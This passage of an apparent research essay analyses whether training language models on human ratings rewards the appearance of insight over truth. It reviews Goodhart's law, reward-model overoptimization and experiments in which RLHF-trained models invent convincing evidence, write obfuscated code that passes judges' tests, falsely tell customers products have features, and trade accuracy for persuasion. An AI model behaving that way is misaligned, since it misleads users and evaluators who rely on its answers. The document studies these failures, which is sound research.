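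He compares the sentences to Zen koans and to the music of John Cage, who used chance to settle the details. He thinks a fair trial would give readers minutes or even months with a sentence, not a few seconds. He admits that contemplation did not help with every sentence. One about gaining access to "the quantum soup itself" did nothing for him.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) reply in *It's still bullshit* that whether a statement is bullshit depends on how someone produced it, not on whether a reader finds it profound. They had expected people to find meaning in the sentences, since that was the premise of the study. They also point out that participants rated the human quotations higher on average, so the random sentences were not as good.

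The researchers then looked for evidence that thoughtful readers were finding real meaning in the random sentences. If they were, better reasoners should have given higher ratings to the sentences in which meaning is easiest to find. The researchers compared the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated random sentences from Study 2. Better reasoners gave lower ratings to both groups, and the correlation between reasoning and ratings was stronger for the highest-rated five (−0.36) than for the lowest-rated five (−0.23).

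This reply does not fully answer Dalton's objection. If a statement's origin determines whether it is bullshit, as it does for Frankfurt, we still don't know whether the sentence about wholeness means anything. Low ratings from good reasoners don't settle that either, because reflective people may, as Pennycook and colleagues suggest, find a meaning and then realize that they supplied it themselves.

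Dalton's interpretation is clear and easy to restate, but he needed some knowledge of Buddhism to produce it. One could ask ten people with the same training to write down separately what the sentence means. If their answers were much the same, the sentence would have some substance for that audience, but if all ten differed, the insights would have come from the readers. Neither Dalton nor Pennycook and colleagues tried this.

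The five lowest-rated sentences in the reply's lists include "Today, science tells us that the essence of nature is joy" and "Your consciousness gives rise to a jumble of neural networks". Both come closer to making a disputable claim than "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth", which tied for the highest rating. The ten sentences in these lists are far too few to prove anything, but they fit Otsuka's suggestion that a sentence seems less profound once readers can tell what it means.

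### Longer and mostly sensible text

The receptivity scale measures how profound readers find sentences that the researchers already know to be empty. Someone judging an essay or a chatbot's answer doesn't know in advance whether the text has substance, so a high profundity rating might reflect a good text or a generous reader. Even a reader who does very well on the scale has only shown that they can reject empty sentences, and few real answers resemble those. The same limit applies to AI systems, which researchers have since tested with the scale.

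A chatbot might answer a question about grief in forty sentences, thirty-six sensible and four empty. A rater who calls the answer profound may be responding to the sensible sentences, the empty ones, or how well the answer reads. A single overall rating can't distinguish these. It also can't be counted as a false alarm, where a rater calls an empty sentence profound, because the answer as a whole is neither a real insight nor an empty sentence.

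The surrounding text could also change how readers take the empty sentences. After thirty-six good sentences, readers might trust the writer enough to excuse the other four, much as Sperber describes with admired authors. Or the four might stand out because they add nothing to the advice around them. The surrounding text might also give them a meaning, as a meditation manual could do for "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" by defining its terms first. Pennycook and colleagues note that vagueness inside a larger meaningful work may not have the same effect as vagueness in isolated statements.

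Two experiments that Turpin and colleagues cite are closer to the case of the forty sentences. Weisberg and colleagues added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings, and readers found the explanations more satisfying, especially when the original explanation was poor. Eriksson added irrelevant mathematics to summaries of scientific papers, and people with graduate degrees in fields such as education and the humanities rated the research higher. The additions were technical rather than lyrical, and neither experiment asked about profundity. But both compared the same text with and without the additions, so the higher ratings can't have come from anything useful in the original.

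## The argument that optimizing for ratings favours appearance over substance

If irrelevant neuroscience makes readers like an explanation more, a process that keeps whatever readers like will tend to keep irrelevant neuroscience. The same should hold for anything else that makes a text feel insightful without adding to what it says. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Where raters cannot check a text, they judge it partly by impression.
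2. The impression a text makes is imperfectly correlated with its substance.
3. Optimization favours whatever raises the rating, for whatever reason it does so.
4. Impression is often cheaper to improve than substance.
5. So strong optimization for ratings widens the gap between how good texts seem and how good they are.

This argument is a special case of Goodhart's law, which began as the economist Charles Goodhart's remark about monetary policy and is now usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The argument implies only that the gap between seeming profound and being true widens, though people often take it to mean that the texts get worse.

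### Do raters go by impression?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in text written by language models while another group rated its overall quality. Refusing a request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and carefully checked 300 examples for errors themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive text. In that experiment, ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of quality at 0.68, although this may be partly because good answers have more to be assertive about.

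One objection is that the crowdworkers in the same experiment may have trusted assertive text because they spent little time on it, not because people can't notice the errors. The researchers found the errors when they checked. A developer who hired experts and gave them an hour per answer would presumably get ratings that depended much less on tone. The premise therefore depends on how ratings are collected, and it is weakest where answers are easy to check.

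### How well does impression track substance?

The correlation between impression and substance is imperfect, so the argument depends on how strong it is and whether it is positive. Hosking and colleagues found evidence for both a positive and a negative correlation. By their own careful count, answers contained fewer factual errors when models were told to use technical language, so sounding expert was a fair sign of being right. Answers in a cautious tone also contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought they contained more.

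The best reason to expect a positive correlation between felt insight and truth is that true insights also feel insightful. But in McGuinness and colleagues' experiment, people's "aha" feelings about their own ideas were a good guide on word puzzles and a weak one on an open-ended task. The results could be quite different for people reading someone else's text.

### What optimization can find, and what it costs

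The third premise is close to true by definition, since a training process that receives only ratings has nothing else to respond to. In practice, developers add other signals, including checks for correctness. Optimization also can't favour a kind of answer that the model never writes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a reward that slightly favours agreement has almost nothing to amplify if the model already gives the correct answer almost always, whatever the user believes.

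Several cases suggest that text can easily look more expert without improving in substance. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a change to a prompt raised a system's score for its stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had begun to mimic the expected wording, but was no more precise at identifying defects. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model trained on a proxy score lost 0.43 in accuracy while its answers gained citations, legalese and about 86 words. *Diptych* (2026) reports a similar pattern in people. When users of a music-production tool revised their judgments with an AI system's help, they wrote more and introduced terms such as "transients" and "stereo width", but expert support for the judgments did not rise to match.

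Still, the appearance of an answer isn't always easier to improve than its substance. A model that knows the capital of Australia can write "Canberra" as easily as "Sydney". Once every answer is fluent, well organized and confident, more polish adds little, and the remaining way to win a comparison may be to say something better. The premise that appearance is easier to improve is most plausible where better substance takes work that the model can't yet do, or that nobody can recognize when it has been done.

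### Choosing the best of a hundred texts

A small model shows what follows if the premises hold. Suppose each text has some amount of truth, $T$, and some amount of seeming, $S$, which is how insightful it looks. Each is measured in standard deviations from the average text and follows a bell curve, and for now the two are independent. The rating is

$$R = T + 2S$$

The 2 can mean either that raters give twice as much weight to how profound a text seems as to how true it is, or that they weigh the two equally but the available texts differ twice as much in how profound they seem. We would expect the second if that is easy to vary.

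The variance of $R$ is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the middle. The best-rated of 100 texts therefore has an average rating of $2.51 \times 2.24 \approx 5.6$. For variables of this kind, the expected truth of a text with a given rating is

$$E[T \mid R] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}\,R = \frac{R}{5}, \qquad E[S \mid R] = \frac{2R}{5}$$

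The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(T,R)$, measures how much truth and the rating vary together. A winner rated 5.6 is on average 1.1 standard deviations above ordinary text in truth and 2.2 above it in seeming.

The highest-rated text is considerably truer than one picked at random, but it still seems truer than it is, by 1.1 standard deviations. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

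The result depends on the rating giving seeming twice the weight of truth. If the rating were $2T + S$, the winner would gain 2.2 in truth and 1.1 in seeming, and the argument's conclusion would be false.

The result also depends on the correlation $\rho$ between truth and seeming. In general, the winner's average truth is $2.51 \times (1 + 2\rho)/\sqrt{5 + 4\rho}$ and its average seeming is $2.51 \times (2 + \rho)/\sqrt{5 + 4\rho}$. The table includes the two correlations from McGuinness and colleagues only as illustrations.

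| Correlation of truth and seeming | Gain in truth | Gain in seeming | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (as for word puzzles) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.16 (as for open-ended ideas) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| −0.6 | −0.3 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

If true insights usually feel insightful, selecting for the feeling mostly works, and the gap is small. If the correlation between truth and seeming insightful is −0.6, the winner is less true than a text picked at random. A text that is one unit truer than average gains one point for its truth, but it also tends to seem 0.6 units less insightful, which lowers its score by 1.2 points, for a net loss of 0.2. This could happen with questions whose honest answer is dull or heavily qualified. "It depends on why you wake up" is often the right answer for a bad sleeper, but it will probably score lower than a single confident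 explanation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a more general version for variables that follow a bell curve. If the goal varies more than the error in the proxy, strict selection always improves the goal, however the two are correlated. In the model above, truth can fall only because the error term, $2S$, varies more than truth does.

They also prove that as selection gets stricter, the rating predicts truth less well among the surviving texts, even though those texts become truer. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. When truth and seeming are independent, the rating correlates with truth at 0.45 across all texts, but at only about 0.21 among the winners of many repeated contests. Among those winners, truth and seeming correlate at about −0.6, because a plain-looking text has to be unusually true to win. Even if readers valued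 both qualities, the most dazzling bestsellers would therefore be less accurate than the drier ones, so finding this pattern does not show that readers prefer falsehood.

### A rule for when truth falls

Reinforcement learning doesn't pick one text out of a hundred but shifts the probabilities of all of them. In the idealized case, with the usual penalty on drift, the trained model writes a text $y$ with probability

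$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{\beta R(y')}}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the starting model and $\beta$ is how hard training pushes towards high ratings. The average truth of what the model writes is then

$$E_\beta[T] = \frac{\sum_y p_0(y)\,T(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}$$

Increasing $\beta$ slightly changes both the top and the bottom of this fraction. Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

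$$\frac{d}{d\beta}E_\beta[T] = E_\beta[T R] - E_\beta[T]\,E_\beta[R] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(T, R)$$

As the model is optimized harder for ratings, the average truth of its writing changes at a rate equal to the covariance between truth and rating. Optimizing slightly harder therefore makes the writing truer if, among the texts the model currently writes, truer ones tend to get higher ratings, and less true if they tend to get lower ones. The derivation doesn't assume a bell curve. Shapira and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the total change from the starting model, and another for choosing the best of several answers. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to state when a proxy keeps rising while the true value stalls or falls.

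Seeming obeys the same rule, so the gap between seeming and truth grows whenever

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(S,R) > \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(T,R)$$

whereas truth falls only if $\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(T,R)$ is below zero. A wider gap and a fall in truth are therefore different claims, and the second needs much stronger evidence. With the rating $T + 2S$, the gap grows at every correlation short of 1, but truth falls only at correlations below −0.5. The four premises support a wider gap. They don't by themselves give any reason to expect a negative covariance.

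Shapira and colleagues tested a version of the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took questions with known answers, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write new answers and kept the one with the highest score. Agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the rule predicts. Selecting by score therefore made the answers more truthful on most prompts, but an overall average would have hidden the minority on which it made them less truthful.

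The covariance can also change sign during training. It stays constant in the bell-curve model, so truth either rises or falls throughout, but it changes sign in an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a poor but dazzling one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose raters score them 2, 1 and 3.

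| Push towards high ratings ($\beta$) | Average rating | Average true quality | Share of poor, dazzling answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.83 | 0.79 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.67 | 44% |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.47 | 86% |

At first the rating looks like a good guide to quality, because nearly all the answers are good or middling and raters rank these correctly. Training removes the middling answers, and quality improves. After that, the only way to raise the rating further is to write more dazzling answers. Anyone who had compared ratings with quality in a sample from the starting model would have found a positive correlation and concluded, correctly at the time, that the ratings were useful.

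### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, three OpenAI researchers, measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They used 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized against a proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by choosing the answer it scored highest out of up to 60,000, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

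The proxy score kept climbing. The gold reward rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves with a distance, $d$, which is the square root of a standard measure (the KL divergence) of how far the optimized model has moved from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much the gold reward gains at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly over-optimization reduces that gain. This $\beta$ is different from the one above, which stood for the push towards high ratings. For best-of-$n$, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose the formula for the gold reward using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

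Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but didn't over-optimize more. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the gold reward fell. If the proxy were the gold reward plus normally distributed random noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, as truth does when seeming is independent of it. They concluded that most of the fall came from the proxy scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helped.

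The gold model stands for the rater, not for the truth, so the experiment shows only that a model trained hard on a prediction of what raters like can end up writing text they like less. Raters who like the wrong things are a separate problem, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. They give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want. A proxy can overestimate how much raters will like an answer while the raters also overestimate how good it is.

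Later researchers have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that learn directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, and finds that correcting for the length of answers didn't eliminate it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, when several learned reward models chose among a growing number of attempts. This result is closer to the present question than results from a simulated rater, because the share of correct answers itself rose and then fell.

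But true quality doesn't have to fall as selection gets stricter. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of selection methods, it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a simple example of a wrong proxy that does no harm. If every score is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

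The effect of optimizing for ratings depends largely on how large the rare errors in those ratings are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that if extreme errors are rare enough, loosening the penalty on drift from the original model keeps improving true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that enormous ones occasionally occur, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original. The reward models they measured seemed to fall into the first, safer category. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm.

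Collecting more ratings increases the achievable gain, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 40%. They observe that optimizing a reward behaves much like using noisy comparisons to pick the best of several draws from a bell curve, which gives the simple model of selection some empirical support.

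### Could experts or fresh ratings close the gap?

Experts who have enough time can tell when work only seems good. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents. If such experts rated every answer, appearance would affect the ratings less, and most of the argument would no longer hold.

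Experts are too expensive to judge every answer in training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the examples of a physician reviewing a clinical note and a lawyer verifying a brief. Developers generally train against a cheap judge instead and use a few expert labels to correct it. If the experts label typical answers, they may never see the kind that causes the trouble. In the example with three answers, an expert who checked 50 random answers from the starting model would have a 36% chance of seeing no dazzling ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose using the expert labels on the answers that training against the cheap judge would make common. In their experiments, on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, this reduced the problem, but the problem remained when the experts labelled typical answers.

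Readers may also tire of a style. The tenth answer that ends on a wistful paradox is less impressive than the first, and raters who read answers all day may tire sooner than a user who asks one question a week. To benefit from this, a developer has to keep collecting new ratings. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh ratings, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions, and the gains can't continue indefinitely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that retraining slows over-optimization but that each round gains less than the last.

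New ratings correct a proxy that no longer matches what raters prefer, but they don't correct the raters' own mistakes. If people get bored with lyrical answers and start to prefer brisk ones with a surprising statistic, training will produce surprising statistics, whether or not they are accurate. Boredom improves the substance of answers only if it leads people to prefer more substantive ones.

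### Where a computer can check the answer

The most serious objection to applying the argument to all AI training is that some rewards don't depend on impressions. For example, training can reward a program for passing its tests or a proof for satisfying a proof checker. In the model's terms, the rating is then close to $T$ alone, and a beautiful but wrong proof gets no reward. Shapira and colleagues say that if such a reward favoured wrong answers, someone must have specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from people's preferences could favour them while working as intended.

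However, a check helps only if training uses it. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell in *From Curiosity to Caution*, even though the problems have right answers, because learned reward models were choosing among the attempts. A check also covers only what it tests, so a proof checker can confirm a theorem without showing that the paragraph explaining why the theorem matters is any good.

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI systems do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A recent evaluation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is consistent with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

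This is roughly what we would expect if the argument were right, since open-ended tasks have to be judged by ratings instead of tests. But it is not strong evidence. The chasm is in what models can do, and it could open simply because reinforcement learning works better with a clear signal, without any model learning to seem better than it is. To support the argument, someone would have to show that ratings of open-ended work had risen faster than its quality.

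The result on philosophical arguments matters because a developer with no automatic check and no budget for experts is likely to use an AI judge, and no automatic check exists for scoring arguments about ethics or free will. Advice is a little easier to check because it has consequences. A developer could test whether people who took the advice about coffee and getting up at a fixed hour slept better than people who were told to let the night finish their sentence, but the test would take weeks, and a rater can choose between the two in fifteen seconds.

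## Experiments on training models for approval or persuasion

Testing whether training for approval widens the gap between seeming right and being right requires comparing a model before and after the training, using a measure of truth that the training did not use. Most experiments that come close to this rely on questions with known answers, such as those on a reading test or about a product's specifications. The experiments measured approval, satisfaction, agreement or changes of opinion, but none had people rate how profound an answer was.

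### Wrong answers that judges accept

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a stated problem. Correctness was checked independently in both tasks. Readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers to the reading questions, and each program was run on an average of 34 tests.

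The training used automated rewards. For the reading task, one reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. For the programming task, the model was rewarded if its program passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

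People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, so a person reading 240 words a minute could read about a fifth of an average passage in three minutes.

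| | Reading, reward from evaluations of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's summary gives these as percentages), so judges approved about 60% more wrong answers in both cases. The researchers calculated these rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. In the first reading condition, judges ended up doing worse than chance.

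The judges put at least as much effort into evaluating the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. It supported one wrong answer about free academic journals with a quotation full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. Without correcting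 the errors, training removed visible flaws that, like awkward sentences, had helped people notice them.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### A reward model that never saw the story

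In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found two serious problems in the code for the reading task. First, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but never the story, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Second, the model in training received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened stories contained enough to determine the answer, it judged that 88.6% of those used in training and 86.4% of those used for validation did not.

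The model was therefore like a student writing about a novel after reading only the first few pages, for a teacher who had not read it. It could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward did not favour finding it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Its choice had almost nothing to do with the question, and only its arguments could improve.

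They then repaired the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, which meant switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose above 70%, compared with about 50% (the same as guessing between two answers) after the original training.

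To find out which change mattered, the researchers put the missing-story problems back but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. Accuracy had declined during training in the original run, but this time it did not. The new model or the new prompts must explain that difference, and the researchers did not test the two separately.

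Chandna and colleagues concluded that "reward hacking", meaning that reward rose while accuracy fell, had disappeared in both new versions. This test is narrower than the original because wrong answers can become more convincing while accuracy stays level, as Wen and colleagues reported. Only human judges could show whether that happened in the new versions, and the re-analysis did not repeat the human study. It also repaired only one of the three settings. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

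In a published reply, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward. A reward model without access to the story was meant to represent a person with no time to check a long text, and earlier research had also used judges who could not read the whole passage. They also noted that common training software often cuts long inputs short. The team had not prompted the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They still described the deception as unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues replied that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations or an opposing debater.

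The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the shortened stories. Developers do use raters who can't check everything, although even the hurried judges in the human study could look up a line in the passage. But withholding most of the story from the model in training puts most of the right answers out of its reach, which doesn't represent any weakness in raters. The paper describes its method as "a standard RLHF pipeline", so it should have stated both choices clearly. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also leaves the story out of the trained model's inputs, so readers could not have worked out from it what each model was given.

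Nobody has contradicted the human judgments. A model trained against a reward that could not check facts wrote arguments that fooled people who could check the facts, at least when those people were in a hurry. The programming result also stands, though its size is in some doubt. But the reading results are poor evidence that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. When right answers were available and the reward model could recognize them, training produced more of them, as the covariance rule predicts. This also fits the original team's finding that training on correctness misled judges much less.

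### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined a model's claims when it has the correct information. In an imaginary shop, a chatbot helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as an OLED television screen. The chatbot has the product's specifications, but the customer can see only the price. The researchers compared Llama models before and after preference training aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The results for Llama-3-8b follow.

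| What the chatbot knew about the feature | Said the product had it, before training | Said the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose too, with more than 80% of responses getting the top rating after training, so approval went up while truthfulness went down. Missing information can't explain the false claims this time, because the chatbot had information showing that the features were absent. But the setting makes a conflict between approval and truthfulness likely, since the customer wants to hear that the cheapest product has the feature and can't check before rating the answer.

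The Bullshit Index is an attempt to measure Frankfurt's indifference to truth. For each statement, the researchers estimate the model's internal belief $p$, the probability it gives to the statement being true when asked in a multiple-choice format. They also record its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

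where $r$ is the correlation between beliefs and claims. An index of 0 means that claims follow beliefs perfectly, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated.

In a made-up example, a chatbot considers four possible features of a television. It gives the first two a 0.9 probability of being present and the last two a 0.1 probability.

| Chatbot | Says each feature is present? | Correlation | Index |
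|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 |
| Consistent liar | No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 |
| Oversells one feature | Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Ignores its beliefs | Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 |
| Says yes to everything | Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

The consistent liar scores zero, the same as the honest chatbot, which fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking whether the correlation is positive or negative. The salesman who says yes to everything is a bigger problem for the index. He seems completely indifferent to the truth, but his claims never vary, so the correlation can't be calculated.

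The index also doesn't measure emptiness, so it captures something about Frankfurt's kind of bullshit but nothing about Cohen's. If the honest chatbot added a line about "adventure that captivates everyone" to each answer, it would still score zero, because its claims about features would still match its beliefs. A chatbot that replied only with "The night finishes your sentence" would get no score, because the formula needs a claim that could be true or false.

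In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after preference training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), which supports the other evidence that the models' claims had come to depend less on their beliefs. The paper also reports scores close to 1 for two commercial models, 0.952 for GPT-4o mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these are much harder to interpret because the researchers calculated them only from cases where the chatbot knew something bad about the product. An honest chatbot would admit the fault every time, so its claims would not vary and the index could not be calculated. The published correlations also don't match these scores. The correlation given for GPT-4o mini, −0.48, would make the index 0.52, whereas −0.048 would make it 0.952, so the printed correlations are probably ten times too large.

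Liang and colleagues also had an AI judge label answers with four kinds of bullshit:

- Empty rhetoric is fluent language that adds no substance.
- Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.
- Weasel words are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest our product may help".
- Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

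Of these, empty rhetoric is the closest to this report's subject. In the shop, it rose by 39.8% after training (apparently percentage points), while paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, with chatbots in roles such as financial adviser or car salesman, all four kinds rose by 8% to 10%.

These labels are shaky because people hardly agree on them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, human raters scored between 0.03 and 0.18. The AI judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, but a majority among people who disagree this much is a weak standard. The judge matched the majority every time at least 80% of raters agreed, so it may be reliable for blatant examples.

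The researchers also estimated how much each kind of bullshit hurt customers' choices. Paltering did the most damage after training, nearly twice as much as before. Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm before or after training. This makes sense in a shop, where a customer who hears that a car has "style, charm, and adventure" learns nothing but isn't told anything false about the engine. Empty rhetoric might do harm when someone asks how to sleep better and gets only the lyrical answer, because it leaves out the useful advice.

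### Selecting replies that change minds

A person can like an answer without believing it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured belief more directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked to an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. An AI system with web search checked 466,769 of the claims from these conversations. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

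In one experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is like choosing the best-rated of a hundred texts, except that the score predicts persuasion instead of approval.

| What changed | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
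|---|---|---|
| Llama models, replies selected by the reward model | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models, trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version compared with August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Selecting for persuasion therefore reduced accuracy, but only slightly. For commercial models, which already had extensive training, selection increased persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. The larger drop in accuracy between the two versions of GPT-4o came with changes to OpenAI's own training. OpenAI does not publish those changes in detail, so outsiders cannot tell which of them was responsible.

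Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it made the model's claims less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When they told a Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasion was correlated with the total number of claims, and after the researchers accounted for that, it had no detectable link with the number of false ones. When a model is pushed to produce more facts, it probably runs short of accurate ones and starts adding false ones.

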